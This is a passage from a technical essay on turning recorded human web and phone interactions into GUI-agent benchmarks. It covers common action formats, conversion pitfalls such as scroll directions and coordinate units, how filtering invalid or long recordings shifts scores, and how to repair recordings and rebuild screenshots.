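The main result is an average gain of 10.22 points, which matches the Recall@5 columns. More than half of that gain comes from GUIAct, which also supplies about three-quarters of the questions in the smaller version. The other four sources gain 6.25 points on average. The same method could have produced a noticeably different average on a different mix of sources.

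Conversion can also change what recordings test. These once tested how well agents operate websites, but the benchmark tests the ability to compare recordings, which web agents don't have. UI-TARS-2B and ShowUI-2B, two models trained to operate websites, got at most 3.3% Recall@1 on any source, about the same as the general-purpose model they start from. This isn't surprising, since nobody had trained them to compare recordings.

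### A minimal common format

To test agents on their choice of actions, a builder does need common names for those actions. The format itself can be small. This is the third step of the flight example, in which the person types Toronto:

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Identifier and instruction | "find one-way flights from New York to Toronto" |
| Observation | Screenshot with its width and height in pixels, plus any page code or accessibility tree | The form with New York filled in |
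| Action type | A name from the common list | type |
| Target | Bounding box, or a point if the source has no box | The destination field |
| Value | Text, option, key, direction, address or app | Toronto |
| Source | Dataset, release, recording number and step number | Recording 212, step 3 |
| Provenance | Who or what produced each part, and the action exactly as the source stored it | Action by a person, instruction by the same person |

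The last two fields let someone go back to the original when an agent's answer looks right and the recorded one looks wrong, or undo a conversion that turns out to be a mistake. Agents don't use these fields when answering questions.

A mapping then assigns every action in every source to a common action:

| Common action | In web datasets | In phone datasets | What the value or target must preserve |
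|---|---|---|---|
| Click | click | click (AndroidControl), touch and lift at nearly the same point (Android in the Wild) | The element's box where there is one |
| Type | type, textInput, input, type_string | type | The text, and whether Enter follows |
| Select | select (Mind2Web, GUIAct, AutoWebGLM), change (WebLINX), selectOption (WebArena) | Usually two taps | The chosen option |
| Scroll | To a position (WebLINX), by an amount (GUIAct), up or down (AutoWebGLM) | A direction (AndroidControl) | Which way the view moves, and how far if known |
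| Swipe | – | Touch and lift at different points (Android in the Wild) | Both points |
| Navigate | load (WebLINX), go, jump_to and switch_tab (AutoWebGLM) | Back, home, open app | The address, app, tab or direction |
| Finish | answer (GUIAct), finish (AutoWebGLM) | Complete or impossible | The answer's text, and whether a person took the step |

Most of the conversion is renaming, but similar names can refer to different actions. GUIAct has both "select", which chooses a value in an element, and "select.text", which highlights text by dragging across it. A script that maps every action beginning with "select" to a dropdown choice would mislabel text highlighting.

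Scrolling takes some arithmetic. WebLINX stores the position on the page to which the person scrolled, while GUIAct stores the distance. To convert a WebLINX position $p_t$ into a distance, the builder has to subtract the previous position:

$$d_t = p_t - p_{t-1}.$$

This requires knowing the page's previous scroll position, including after a new page has loaded. The order of the numbers also differs, with WebLINX putting the horizontal coordinate first and GUIAct putting the vertical distance first. A script that reads both in the same order would turn one dataset's vertical scrolls into horizontal ones.

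### Formats for training and formats for testing

*Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-developed common format for agent recordings, though it is meant to make it easier to train agents on many datasets at once rather than to evaluate them. In this format, a trajectory has an identifier, an alternating sequence of actions and observations, and a free-form field for anything else. An action is a function call, a piece of code or a message. A click on a website becomes a function call with the element as its argument. A web observation can include the page's HTML, accessibility tree, address and window size, and optionally a screenshot.

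The main benefit of a common format is less programming. Each agent framework expects its own training format, so converting $D$ datasets for $A$ frameworks takes $D \times A$ scripts without a common format and $D + A$ with one. The scripts that convert 13 datasets to the common format total 4,892 lines of code, and a script from that format to an agent framework averages 77 lines. For 100 frameworks, Song and colleagues estimate that the common format reduces the total from 489,200 lines to 12,592.

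They also showed that the converted data keeps enough information to be useful for training. A 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebArena rose from 4.5% to 21.0% after training on a mixture of the 13 datasets, which cover programming and tool use as well as browsing.

That is weaker evidence about tests, because errors do less harm in training than in a test. A few wrong actions make little difference to a model trained on the 1.3 million trajectories in this collection. In a test with 1,000 steps, ten wrong reference answers lower the score of every agent that acts correctly by one percentage point. Training also requires only one good action per step to imitate, but scoring a test requires knowing which other actions are acceptable, or at least how large the target is, so that a click near the edge of a button counts.

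The agent being tested also has to be told which actions it can use. If the recorded answer is "press Enter" and the agent wasn't told about that action, its score will partly measure whether it guessed that the action was available. A test therefore has to keep the same list of actions shown to agents, comparison rule for each action, and set of recordings, whereas a training set can change its mixture from one run to the next.

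Some additions that help training would spoil a test. For example, the protocol automatically checks whether at least 80% of function calls have an English explanation. If a test showed the explanation for the current step, such as "I should click Search now", it would give away the answer.

The protocol's version of Mind2Web has no such explanations, but 10% of its actions are messages, while the original dataset has only clicks, typing and selections. Recordings average 9.7 rounds, so each has about one message, presumably a closing statement. A model can learn from this message when to stop, but a benchmark that scored it would be comparing agents with the conversion script rather than with the workers.

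The average length of a Mind2Web task also depends on the conversion. It is 7.3 actions in the original dataset, 6.6 screens in the retrieval dataset and 9.7 rounds in the protocol. *AgentOhana*, an earlier collection by Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), has an average of 1.0 turn, apparently because it treats each step as a trajectory. These versions contain different subsets and count different things, so a claim that one dataset has longer tasks than another means little until both use the same unit.

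Song and colleagues leave a common format for evaluation to future work. *FedGUI* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) needed one for its benchmark for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. To imitate users with different devices, the benchmark merges nine sources of phone, web and desktop tasks, including Mind2Web, GUIAct, AndroidControl, Android in the Wild and GUI-Odyssey.

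The common list has 17 actions. Six apply on every platform: click, type, scroll, wait, complete and impossible. Phones have six more, including long press and open app, and websites and desktops share another five, including double-click and keyboard shortcuts. Before building any training set, Wang and colleagues set aside 100 recordings from each source as a fixed test set. Each source therefore has the same number of test tasks, so a dataset with more recordings can't dominate the test.

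The conversion also simplifies actions. Highlighting and copying text becomes a single "copy" action with the text as its value. An agent no longer has to find the beginning and end of the passage on the screen, which may have been the hard part. Pressing Enter becomes a keyboard shortcut on the web and desktop, but the merged action list also has a separate "press Enter" action for phones. The published prompt that tells agents which actions they may use leaves out the phone version. If the phone recordings still contain it, a model trained on them can learn it from examples, while a model that wasn't, such as GPT-5, has to guess. That would favour the trained models in a comparison.

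Giving actions the same names across platforms doesn't mean that an agent can use them on every platform. A model that Wang and colleagues trained only on desktop recordings predicted the right action type on 54% of AndroidControl steps, but got the whole action right on 10%. Most steps in such data are clicks, so a model can often predict the action type without knowing where to click. Builders who merge datasets should be wary of reporting action-type accuracy alone, since it makes the merge look more successful than it is.

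*FedGUI* also shows why a merged dataset needs a provenance field. People recorded the GUI-Odyssey tasks on emulated devices, but *FedGUI* describes the dataset as the product of automated synthesis on simulators. Anyone who relied on this description to keep only human recordings would wrongly remove GUI-Odyssey along with AgentSynth, another source, which is synthetic.

### One search recorded in two ways

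Suppose two datasets each have a recording of someone doing the task "search for a wireless mouse and open the first result". Both people did exactly the same thing, but the recording tools split it into different steps.

| Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|
| Type "wireless mouse" in the search box, with Enter | Click the search box |
| | Type "wireless mouse" |
| | Press Enter |
| Click the first result | Click the first result |

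AutoWebGLM's typing action has a setting for whether to press Enter afterward, as in dataset A, while GUIAct stores typing and pressing Enter as separate actions, as in dataset B.

Two agents could both do this task on a live website using different actions. One might type straight into the box and submit in the same action, while the other clicks, types and presses Enter separately.

The direct agent gets both steps right on dataset A and two of four on dataset B. On dataset B, it types when the recorded answer is to click. When the text is already in the box, it clicks the magnifying glass because it has no separate Enter action. The step-by-step agent gets all four steps right on dataset B but only one of two on dataset A, where it clicks the search box instead of typing.

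| Agent | Dataset A | Dataset B | Macro average | Micro average | Tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types and submits at once | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 75% | 67% | 1 of 2 |
| Clicks, types, presses Enter | 1 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 75% | 83% | 1 of 2 |

Neither agent is better at searching, but the step-by-step agent leads by 16 points on the micro average because that average gives more weight to dataset B's style, which produces more steps. The two agents tie on the macro average only because this example has one task from each dataset. With three tasks in dataset B's style for every one in dataset A's, the step-by-step agent would also lead on the macro average, by 25 points (87.5% against 62.5%).

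Splitting actions also makes it harder to get a whole task right. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, it completes the two-step version 81% of the time and the four-step version 66% of the time.

The agent's history changes as well. *iSHIFT* (Mehrotra, Bonthu et al., 2025) describes a small agent that sees only the two most recent actions, to save computation. After opening the first result in dataset A, this agent would still see "wireless mouse" in its history. In dataset B it would see only "press Enter" and "click the first result", not the search term. The original instruction helps here, but it wouldn't in a task where the agent had to look up the search term on an earlier page.

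How a source divides actions can even affect which tasks are kept. For *OmegaUse*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) filtered web and phone recordings for training by requiring a minimum length, for example more than three steps. That rule would keep the mouse search from dataset B but discard the same search from dataset A. GAE-Bench's upper limit, by contrast, is more likely to exclude recordings with finely divided actions. By the formula above, dataset B's version would also yield 31 retrieval questions, compared with 15 from dataset A's, not counting the questions about screen descriptions.

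The builder can usually merge dataset B's three search actions into one by keeping the screenshot from before the click, combining the text with the Enter, and dropping the two screenshots in between. This is only safe if the click and the typing have the same target and that target is visible in the first screenshot. On many sites, the search box appears only after the user clicks a magnifying glass. If the builder merges those steps, the recorded answer is to type into a box that the agent can't see.

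Converting dataset A to dataset B's format is harder because it requires one screenshot of the selected but empty box and another with the text typed in, and dataset A has neither. When combining the two styles, it is therefore better to convert to the longer action and keep the original steps in the provenance field. Alternatively, the builder can leave the recordings unchanged and have the scorer accept both styles.

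### What a shared action list loses

Some datasets have already combined actions that others record separately. Mind2Web counts hovering and pressing Enter as clicks, whereas WebLINX, GUIAct and AutoWebGLM have a separate hover action. In a merged benchmark, an agent that hovers over a menu to open it could be marked right on a WebLINX task and wrong on a Mind2Web task, even if both annotators hovered. Relabeling every hover as a click would make the data consistent, but an agent that clicks on a menu that only opens on hover would then also get full marks. Mind2Web's saved session traces might make it possible to restore the original actions, which would avoid both problems.

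Zhang and colleagues list hover only as a web action in *OmegaUse*. Desktop programs also show menus and hints when the pointer rests on an item, so a desktop recording converted to this format would have to label hovering as some other action or leave it out.

Scroll directions cause a more serious error, because the labels can be exactly reversed. To read further down a page on a phone, a person moves a finger up. One dataset may call this "scroll down", after the movement of the view, and another "swipe up", after the finger. If the builder maps both to "scroll" and keeps the direction, half the recorded answers point the wrong way. An agent that correctly scrolls down would then fail those steps every time. Where the dataset has the points at which the finger touched and lifted, the builder can calculate the direction. With $y$ measured from the top of the screen, the view moves down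 the page if

$$y_{\text{touch}} - y_{\text{lift}} > 0.$$

*OmegaUse* stores a start point, an end point and a direction for each scroll, but does not specify what moves in that direction, such as the finger or the page. Its training reward for scrolling requires both the points and the direction to match, so a source with the opposite convention would teach the model to scroll the wrong way. Comparing the screens before and after ten scrolls from each source should be enough to catch a mismatch.

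Coordinates need the same kind of check. Some datasets give a click in pixels and others as a fraction of the screen. The conversion is simple,

$$x' = x/W, \qquad y' = y/H,$$

as long as $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the screen on which the person clicked. Take a tap at pixel (540, 1200) on a phone whose screen is 1,080 by 2,400 pixels. That is the exact centre. If the dataset's publisher shrank the screenshots to half size to save space and the builder divides by the new dimensions, the tap lands in the bottom right corner. (Finding out which element a correctly converted point belongs to is a separate problem, with errors of its own.)

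The choice of units also changes what a tolerance means. Android in the Wild measures its 14% tolerance in fractions of screen width and height, which allows an error of 151 pixels sideways or 336 pixels up or down on the same phone. Wang and colleagues use 14% of the screen's diagonal, or 368 pixels in any direction. For a target in the middle of the screen, this increases the accepted area from 6% of the screen to 16%. If two benchmarks use the same recordings and both report a 14% tolerance, an agent that clicks somewhat inaccurately will score much higher on the one that measures by the diagonal.

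Builders often add a final "done" action to recordings that lack one so that the sources match, but this changes the scores. Suppose a recording has seven actions and an agent gets four right, or 57%. If the builder adds an eighth "finish" step, the agent's score becomes 63% if it stops correctly and 50% if it doesn't. The effect on task success is larger, since an agent that gets all seven original actions right but fails to stop now fails the task. The added step also requires a screenshot taken after the last action. If the recording doesn't include one, the agent has to judge whether the task is finished from a screenshot taken before the last action, when the task was still unfinished.

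GUIAct's "answer" action contains the reply to the user, so for a task such as finding a price, it is the only step that shows whether the agent read the page correctly. If a builder drops this action, the benchmark only checks whether the agent reached the right page. If a builder maps Android in the Wild's "impossible" to a general "finish", the benchmark rewards an agent for declaring success on a task it should have declined.

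Rare actions are the easiest to lose without noticing. Mehrotra and colleagues rewrote AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey to match the 12 actions they list for Android in the Wild. That list has no long press, which both of the other datasets include, and no equivalent of AndroidControl's "open app" and "wait". In describing the conversion, they don't explain what happened to the steps that used these actions.

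Keeping a rare action such as a long press under its own name, with a separate count of how often it occurs, adds only one line to the list of actions that agents see. The alternatives all cause problems. If the benchmark builder deletes a long press, the next screenshot shows a menu that nothing in the history explains. If the builder relabels it as a click, an agent that correctly long-presses fails the step, while one that taps and opens the wrong thing passes. Removing the whole recording avoids both errors, but it also removes tasks such as selecting several photos at once, which people often start with a long press. Long presses are so rare that any of these changes would hardly affect the average score, but the benchmark would lose its only evidence of whether agents can perform them.

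## Removing invalid trajectories

Conversion does nothing for a recording that stops halfway through its task. That is one kind of invalid trajectory, a recording that can't serve as a test because it is incomplete, failed, corrupt or inconsistent with its instruction. If a builder leaves such recordings in, every agent loses points on questions that have no right answer. But filters also catch recordings that are merely long or unusual, and those are often the ones agents find hardest. (A sound recording with one wrong answer in it, such as a tap stored just beside its button, needs a correction to that step, which is a later job.)

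### Defects and the cheapest tests for them

| Defect | Example | Cheapest test | Where the test goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successful end | The person gives up before checkout | Read the last action or the outcome tag | Some datasets store neither, and some people declare success too early |
| Missing step | A tap on the search bar leads straight to the results | Look for gaps in step numbers and times, then have a model compare the screens before and after | Some apps really do skip a screen, for example by filling in a saved address |
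| Missing target | The page has no element with the recorded identifier | Look up the identifier, or check that the point lies on the screen | It misses a wrong element that does exist |
| Broken page code | The page's file ends halfway | Open it in a browser and flag blank pages | Some pages really are blank |
| Duplicate frame | Two steps have the same screenshot | Compare the image files byte by byte | It misses frames that differ only in the clock, and flags actions with no visible effect, such as copying text |
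| Mismatched instruction | The instruction asks for a blue shirt, but nobody picks a colour | Search the typed text and clicked labels for the instruction's names, dates and numbers | It flags synonyms and default settings |
| Goal met at the start | "Turn on Wi-Fi", with Wi-Fi already on | Look at the first screen | The first screen may not show the setting |
| Traces of the recording tool | A coloured frame surrounds the element the person selected | Look through twenty screenshots per source, then search the rest for the tool's colours | It misses rare traces |

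The missing search step is an example from *GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The gap also affects later steps, because the agent's history no longer contains the search term. *GUI-CC* also describes taps on an app's icon that land on a page deep inside the app. The check for goals already met comes from *UI-Mate* (2026), which applies it to runs by software agents. *UI-Mate* also requires evidence from the recorded screens and actions for every result the instruction asks for, since the last screen can look right when the task is only half finished.

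Marks left by the recording tool can make a test too easy. Some tools, such as Mind2Web's, highlight the selected element. If the tool saves the screenshot after the highlight appears, the agent can see where to click.

Duplicate frames occur either because the recording tool saved the same moment twice or because the person's tap did nothing. If the person then repeats the tap, the first one probably missed the button, and scoring agents against it would reward them for missing the button too.

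*TongUI* (2025), which turns online tutorials into trajectories, uses a simple method to remove frames unrelated to the interface. An existing agent labels each frame with an action, and the pipeline discards the frame if the label is "wait" or a request for the user. This would also remove genuine loading screens, where waiting is the correct action.

Deciding whether a task succeeded, or whether its instruction fits, often takes judgement, and builders increasingly leave that to a model. For *GUI-360°*, a dataset of agent runs in Windows office programs, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 break each instruction into criteria and accept only runs that met all of them. The model agreed with human annotators on 86 of 100 runs. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives 94% agreement on 320 runs for its own cleaning step.

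Those rates are less useful for human recordings, most of which are valid. Suppose that 25 of every 1,000 recordings are invalid, and that a model misjudges 14% of both the valid and the invalid ones. It would catch about 22 of the 25 invalid recordings and reject more than 130 valid ones. Such a model can flag recordings for a person to review, but it shouldn't delete them.

### Filters that builders have used

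Deng and colleagues checked all 2,411 of the original Mind2Web demonstrations themselves and discarded only 61, or 2.5%. They repaired many of the remaining 2,350, rewriting the descriptions of 390 tasks to fit the recorded actions and removing unnecessary steps from 187. They also made tasks start and end consistently. For example, they cut actions that closed pop-ups, and they ended a task at the search results if the instruction didn't ask for a particular item to be opened. Discarding every task that needed a new description or fewer steps would have brought the total removed to between 451 and 638, or 19% to 26% of the collection, depending on how many needed both.

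The released dataset still contained faults. To test their agent Navi on Mind2Web, Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Windows AgentArena*, removed "a small number" of tasks with a missing target element or broken HTML, without giving the number. Navi's best version got 45.2% of steps right, and they set this beside 38.3% for SeeAct, an earlier agent that used a different model. How much could the removal have helped? If no agent can get the removed steps right, removing a share $x$ of all steps raises a score from $s$ to

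$$\frac{s}{1-x}.$$

Raising a score from 38.3% to 45.2% this way would require removing 15% of the steps, which is a large share. Removing 3% would still add 1.4 points to a score like Navi's, and papers often report gains of that size as progress.

GUI-CC has the most explicit rules. It tests world models, which in this case are programs that predict the next screen from the current screen and an action. Fu and colleagues wanted clean phone recordings of moderate length, and they filtered GUI-Odyssey with six rules:

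| Rule for keeping a recording | What it is meant to remove | Sound recordings it can also remove |
|---|---|---|
| The last action marks success | Failed or interrupted tasks | Tasks that the person rightly declared impossible |
| 5 to 20 steps | Tasks too short to test consistency, or too complex to control | Quick everyday tasks and the most demanding ones |
| Taps, typing and long presses make up more than half the steps | Aimless operation | Reading through a long article |
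| No action occurs more than three times in a row | Repetition | Scrolling down a long list, or tapping "+" four times to book for five people |
| Home and app switching make up at most half the steps | Recordings that mostly show the home screen | Comparing details back and forth between two apps |
| The device is a phone | Different screen shapes | All tablet and foldable tasks |

GPT-5.5 then looked at each action with the screens before and after it. If it judged that the action couldn't have produced the next screen, Fu and colleagues discarded the whole trajectory. This is harder on long recordings. If the model wrongly flags a share $f$ of sound steps, independently of one another, a sound recording with $n$ steps survives with probability

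$$(1-f)^n.$$

With $f$ = 2%, 90% of sound 5-step recordings pass, but only 67% of sound 20-step recordings do. Fu and colleagues chose 500 of the recordings that passed, preferring those in which many steps depend on several earlier screens.

Fu and colleagues don't report how many recordings each rule removed, which makes one discrepancy harder to explain. The rules count typing as a meaningful action, but typing isn't among the five action types listed for the final recordings. The list may just omit it, but if the conversion to their format had lost the typing steps, the GPT-5.5 check would have received searches with no search term and discarded those recordings as faulty. Counts of each action type before and after every stage would show which happened.

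Rules written for one dataset can also fail completely on another. *FocusMem* (2026), which filters agent runs for training, removes any run that doesn't end in an explicit stop. That rule would discard every recording in Mind2Web, which has no stop action. A rule based on task success can't be applied to AndroidControl, because the published files contain neither a stop action nor the annotators' outcome tags. A builder who merges datasets therefore has to write separate rules for each source, or at least check how each rule affects each source.

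### How much each source loses

In *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the counts that are missing elsewhere. To train world models, they merged five phone datasets, including AITZ, which has written reasoning for its actions. They counted transitions (a screen, an action and the next screen) rather than whole recordings.

| Source | Before filtering | After removing duplicates | After quality filters | Share kept |
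|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android in the Wild (Google apps) | 18,995 | 12,657 | 10,048 | 53% |
| AMEX | 38,630 | 31,206 | 29,494 | 76% |
| AITZ | 14,218 | 9,665 | 9,203 | 65% |
| AndroidControl | 74,722 | 33,972 | 31,476 | 42% |
| GUI-Odyssey | 118,506 | 34,710 | 22,394 | 19% |
| Total as published | 263,071 | 122,210 | 102,615 | 39% |

The figures in the first column add up to 265,071 rather than the stated total, so one of them or the total is wrong. The other columns match their totals. Xu and colleagues kept GUI-Odyssey for testing, which left 80,221 transitions for training.

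Deduplication removed about 141,000 of the 160,000 lost transitions. Xu and colleagues attribute the largest reduction to a filter that removed near-blank search pages, but this is inconsistent with their own counts.

They treated two transitions as duplicates if the action type was the same and an image model rated both the starting screens and the resulting screens more than 0.95 similar. That makes sense for training, where a thousand copies of the same home screen teach very little. In a test it causes two problems. Removing single transitions leaves holes in the recordings, so the benchmark can no longer measure task success. The rule also ignores what was typed, so entering "Boston" and "Denver" in the same field could count as one transition if the screens look alike. (Duplicates that appear in both the training and the test data are a separate problem.)

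One quality filter resembles the GUI-CC check. A model receives the two screens in a transition and proposes five actions that might connect them, and the transition stays only if the recorded action is among them. For another filter, Xu and colleagues had models write HTML for each screen, then discarded transitions whose rendered HTML looked too different from the screenshot. This filter has little to do with the quality of the recordings. HTML often can't reproduce photographs, so the filter is more likely to discard a flawless recording from a photo-heavy shopping app than one from a settings menu.

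Filtering also cut GUI-Odyssey's share of the transitions from 45% to 22% and raised AMEX's from 15% to 29%. In a test set, this change would give AMEX more weight in a micro average.

### How filtering changes what the score measures

A maximum length removes difficult tasks and a minimum removes easy ones, because an agent has more to remember and more chances to go wrong in a task with 30 steps than in one with six. *FocusMem* keeps only runs of 8 to 15 steps, so even an average Mind2Web task, with 7.3 actions, would be too short.

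Keeping only successful recordings can remove a disproportionate number of long ones. In GUI-360°, agents completed 26% of the tasks. Mu and colleagues put the successful runs in the main dataset and released 62,170 failed ones separately. The successful runs average 7.7 steps and the failed ones 17.6. Some of the extra steps were presumably wasted, but harder tasks also need more steps. The success rate was also higher in Word (31%) than in PowerPoint (22%), so keeping only the successes increases Word's share of the dataset relative to PowerPoint's.

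Filtering runs by success also removes evidence of how people recover from mistakes. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) notes that failed runs can contain correct steps and useful reflections, while successful runs can contain wrong actions, so its pipeline judges each step separately and keeps good ones from both. *FocusMem* instead has a language model score each run on criteria that include steady progress and whether it looks like the work of "a competent human who already knows this website". That may produce good examples to imitate, but it would remove from a benchmark the kind of wrong turns that AMEX and AgentNet deliberately kept.

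Some filters remove tasks before anyone records them. Mu and colleagues started with 79,075 candidate tasks for GUI-360° and kept 59,553. The largest group they excluded, between 12% and 16% of the candidates depending on the program, needed more than one application. GUI-360° therefore can't be used to test whether an agent can find a table in a document, rework it in Excel and copy the result into PowerPoint, which is their own example of typical desktop work.

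The riskiest filter for a benchmark is one that removes the steps a model fails to solve. Yang and colleagues used one on their training data. They first merged seven sources and removed incomplete recordings, recordings with fewer than 3 or more than 50 steps, and compound actions that their format couldn't express. This left 170,000 steps from 19,000 trajectories. They then had Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, predict the action at each step ten times, and dropped the step if fewer than three predictions matched the recording. This filter and a check of the click coordinates left 81,000 steps from 9,000 trajectories.

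The filter removes recorded actions that a decent model almost never predicts, on the assumption that they are probably wrong. Some may be correct but difficult. If the model has a 20% chance of predicting a correctly recorded action, it gets fewer than three matches in ten attempts 68% of the time. With a 60% chance, this happens about 1% of the time. Filtering a test this way would delete most of the steps that Qwen3-VL-8B usually gets wrong and keep nearly all the ones it usually gets right, which would raise its score and probably the scores of related models.

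To see how these effects add up, suppose a builder tests two agents on 100 recordings, ten of which are broken. The averages here are macro averages.

| Recordings | Number | Agent A, steps right | Agent B, steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 70% | 60% |
| More than 20 steps | 20 | 40% | 60% |
| Four or more scrolls in a row | 20 | 50% | 60% |
| Broken | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| **Average of all recordings** | 100 | 55% | 56% |
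| **Average without the broken ones** | 90 | 59% | 60% |
| **Average with length and repetition rules as well** | 50 | 70% | 60% |

Agent A's average rises by 15 points, although the agent hasn't changed. Only four of those points come from removing broken recordings. The other 11 come from no longer testing it on long tasks and scrolling, which it is bad at. Agent B was slightly ahead of Agent A and is now ten points behind it.

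In general, if a filter removes a share $q$ of the recordings, the macro average changes by

$$q\,(m_{\text{kept}} - m_{\text{removed}}),$$

where $m_{\text{kept}}$ and $m_{\text{removed}}$ are the agent's averages on the recordings that stay and those that go. For agent A, that is 0.5 × (70 − 40) = 15 points. The formula doesn't tell a builder whether the removed recordings were broken or hard, so somebody has to look at a sample of them.

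### Repairing instead of discarding

Part of a faulty recording can often be kept. Offline evaluation scores each step separately, so if an app crashed at step 8, the first seven steps can still be good test items. They can't count towards task success, because the recording has no ending. If the person instead failed by taking a wrong path, the steps before the failure may also be wrong, and someone has to find where the person first went off course.

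Faulty steps can also stay in the history without being scored, like the wrong turns in AMEX and AgentNet. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* does this in training data. When a run contains repeated actions, the model sees them in the history but isn't trained to produce them. In a test, the agent would see that someone had tapped an unresponsive button three times, and the first scored step would be that person's next action.

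Deleting a single step is riskier. Mu and colleagues remove any step that lacks an action, a screenshot or essential metadata. That is fine for separate questions such as "where is the Bold button?", but in a sequence it creates the missing-step defect that other builders try to detect. A cut is safe if the screen before it matches the screen after it. The mistaken visit to "Hotels" in the flight example starts and ends on the same page, so both of its steps can go. Cutting a click that closes a pop-up also means dropping the screenshot with the pop-up in it. (A missing screenshot can sometimes be rebuilt from the stored page code.)

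Rewriting the instruction takes little work, and Deng and colleagues made this repair most often, but it can change the task. If the instruction asks for nonstop flights and the worker forgot to set that filter, the builder can delete the word "nonstop". The instruction then matches the recording, but the test loses its most demanding condition because one worker overlooked it. Recording the task again would keep the condition, if the website still works the same way.

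Yang and colleagues discarded doubtful steps from their training data but corrected errors in their test sets. This seems right, because training data is plentiful and losing some hard examples does limited harm, whereas removing a hard task from a test makes the test easier. A test is also small enough for people to review by hand, as Deng and colleagues did with more than 2,400 tasks. I would discard a test recording only when nobody can work out what the right action was.

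### What a builder should publish

Anyone who wants to repeat the filtering needs the exact rules, their thresholds, the code or prompts that apply them, and the number of recordings and steps that each rule removed from each source. *TreeCUA* (2026), which generates its data with agents, reports counts and the average number of steps before and after filtering, so a reader can see whether the filter favoured short tasks. Mu and colleagues break down their excluded tasks by reason and by program, which shows that work across several applications is missing. Counts for each action type would show whether rare actions such as long presses remained after filtering.

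A list of the removed recordings, with the reason for each, takes almost no effort to release and lets others disagree with individual decisions. If a model made some of those decisions, the builder should report how often it rejected good recordings and how often it accepted bad ones, because a single agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these two errors.

Finally, the builder should publish several agents' scores before filtering, after filtering, and on the removed recordings alone. The scores on the removed recordings help check the filter, because agents should do badly on recordings that are really broken. If a strong agent gets half the steps right in a group that the filter removed, many of those recordings were probably sound, and the builder should review the rule that removed them.

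## Rebuilding missing or faulty screenshots and page states

A trajectory with a bad screenshot may still have a clear instruction and correct actions, so it makes sense to try repairing the observation before dropping the step. The builder can rebuild it from an image in a trace, the page's code, or video. Any of these repairs can make the test easier or harder than the task the person did.

### How observations go missing

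Some datasets don't come with convenient screenshots. Deng and colleagues designed Mind2Web for agents that read text, so its main release gives every step as HTML. The screenshots are in a separate raw dump of about 300 GB, according to Hugging Face's *Multimodal-Mind2Web* page.

Other datasets have screenshots of the wrong moment, because a page can take seconds to settle after a click and the recording tool has to choose when to capture it. *Work2Skill* (2026), which turns recordings of people into reusable skills for agents, describes a recorder that can reuse a frame up to 1.5 seconds old as the "before" screenshot of a click. After the click, the recorder waits for the screen to stop changing. If that takes too long, it either saves the unfinished screen with a flag or saves nothing. By default, it also limits each session to 64 frames, with a few exemptions. An agent may still learn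 a procedure from such a recording, but a test needs a correct frame for every scored step.

A whole dataset can also be off by one. Some tools save a frame just before each action and others just after it, so *VeriCUA* (2026), a system for judging recorded agent runs, has to declare for each dataset which convention applies. If frame $f_t$ shows the screen after action $t$, the observation for step $t$ is the previous frame,

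$$o_t = f_{t-1},$$

and the first step has no observation unless the tool also saved the starting screen. A builder who overlooks this would, in the flight example, ask agents to type Toronto into a form that already says Toronto. Looking at ten typing steps from each source is enough to catch the mistake, because the text shouldn't be on the screen yet.

Websites change, so a builder who revisits a page to replace a missing screenshot may find different content at the same address. *A Large Visual, Qualitative and Quantitative Dataset of Web Pages* (2021) describes a script that took screenshots of live pages. Some of the screenshots showed notices about suspended accounts, maintenance or missing pages. Those sites had not returned the usual error codes, so people had to find the notices by eye.

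### Extracting screenshots from stored traces

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SeeClick*, built an agent that takes only screenshots as input. To test it on Mind2Web, they extracted an image and a target box for every step from the raw dump. The images showed whole pages, some as large as 1,920 by 12,000 pixels, or about eleven ordinary screens tall. Tall captures are typical of the dataset. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024) reports a median height of 4,200 pixels, with a fifth of the images above 7,000.

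The models of the time couldn't handle images that large. Unless the target was already near the top, Cheng and colleagues cut out a window of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at a random position around it. If the target's top edge is at height $y$ in the full image and the target is $h$ pixels tall, a window starting at height $c$ contains all of it when

$$y + h - 1080 \le c \le y,$$

and the target's new position is $y - c$. For a button 40 pixels tall at $y = 5000$, the window can start anywhere from 3,960 to 5,000. If it starts at 4,400, the button is 600 pixels down in the new image. The random offset matters, because with the target always in the centre, an agent could learn to click the middle of the picture.

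This kind of crop guarantees that the target is visible. The person had to scroll to reach a button 5,000 pixels down the page, but the agent sees it without scrolling. Mind2Web has no scroll action, so it wouldn't test scrolling even with full-page screenshots. But the crop also makes the button easier to find than it would be on the full page. On the tallest captures, it removes ten-elevenths of the page, including most of the wrong buttons.

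The crop also reveals part of the answer, because the builder needs to know where the person clicked in order to place it. An agent shown only the bottom of a page can infer that the next action is there. If the same goal can be reached through a search box at the top, the agent can't see that box.

After training on the same data, SeeClick got 25.5% of cross-task steps right, compared with 13.3% for Qwen-VL, the model it was built on. Both models saw the same crops, so the comparison is fair. Neither figure measures how often an agent would find the target if it had to scroll there first.

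A builder can avoid this problem without a live website. The agent first sees the top 1,080 pixels of a full-page capture, and when it scrolls, the test program shows it the next window from the same image. Scrolls don't count as steps, so the score still covers only the recorded actions. The windows won't exactly match what the person saw. A menu bar that follows the reader down the page usually appears only once in a full-page capture. Many sites also load pictures only when the reader gets close to them, so the capture can have blank areas. *ScreenParse* (2026), a dataset of rendered web pages, supports scrolling through the page before a full-page capture to trigger this loading, but uses only the top window for its own data.

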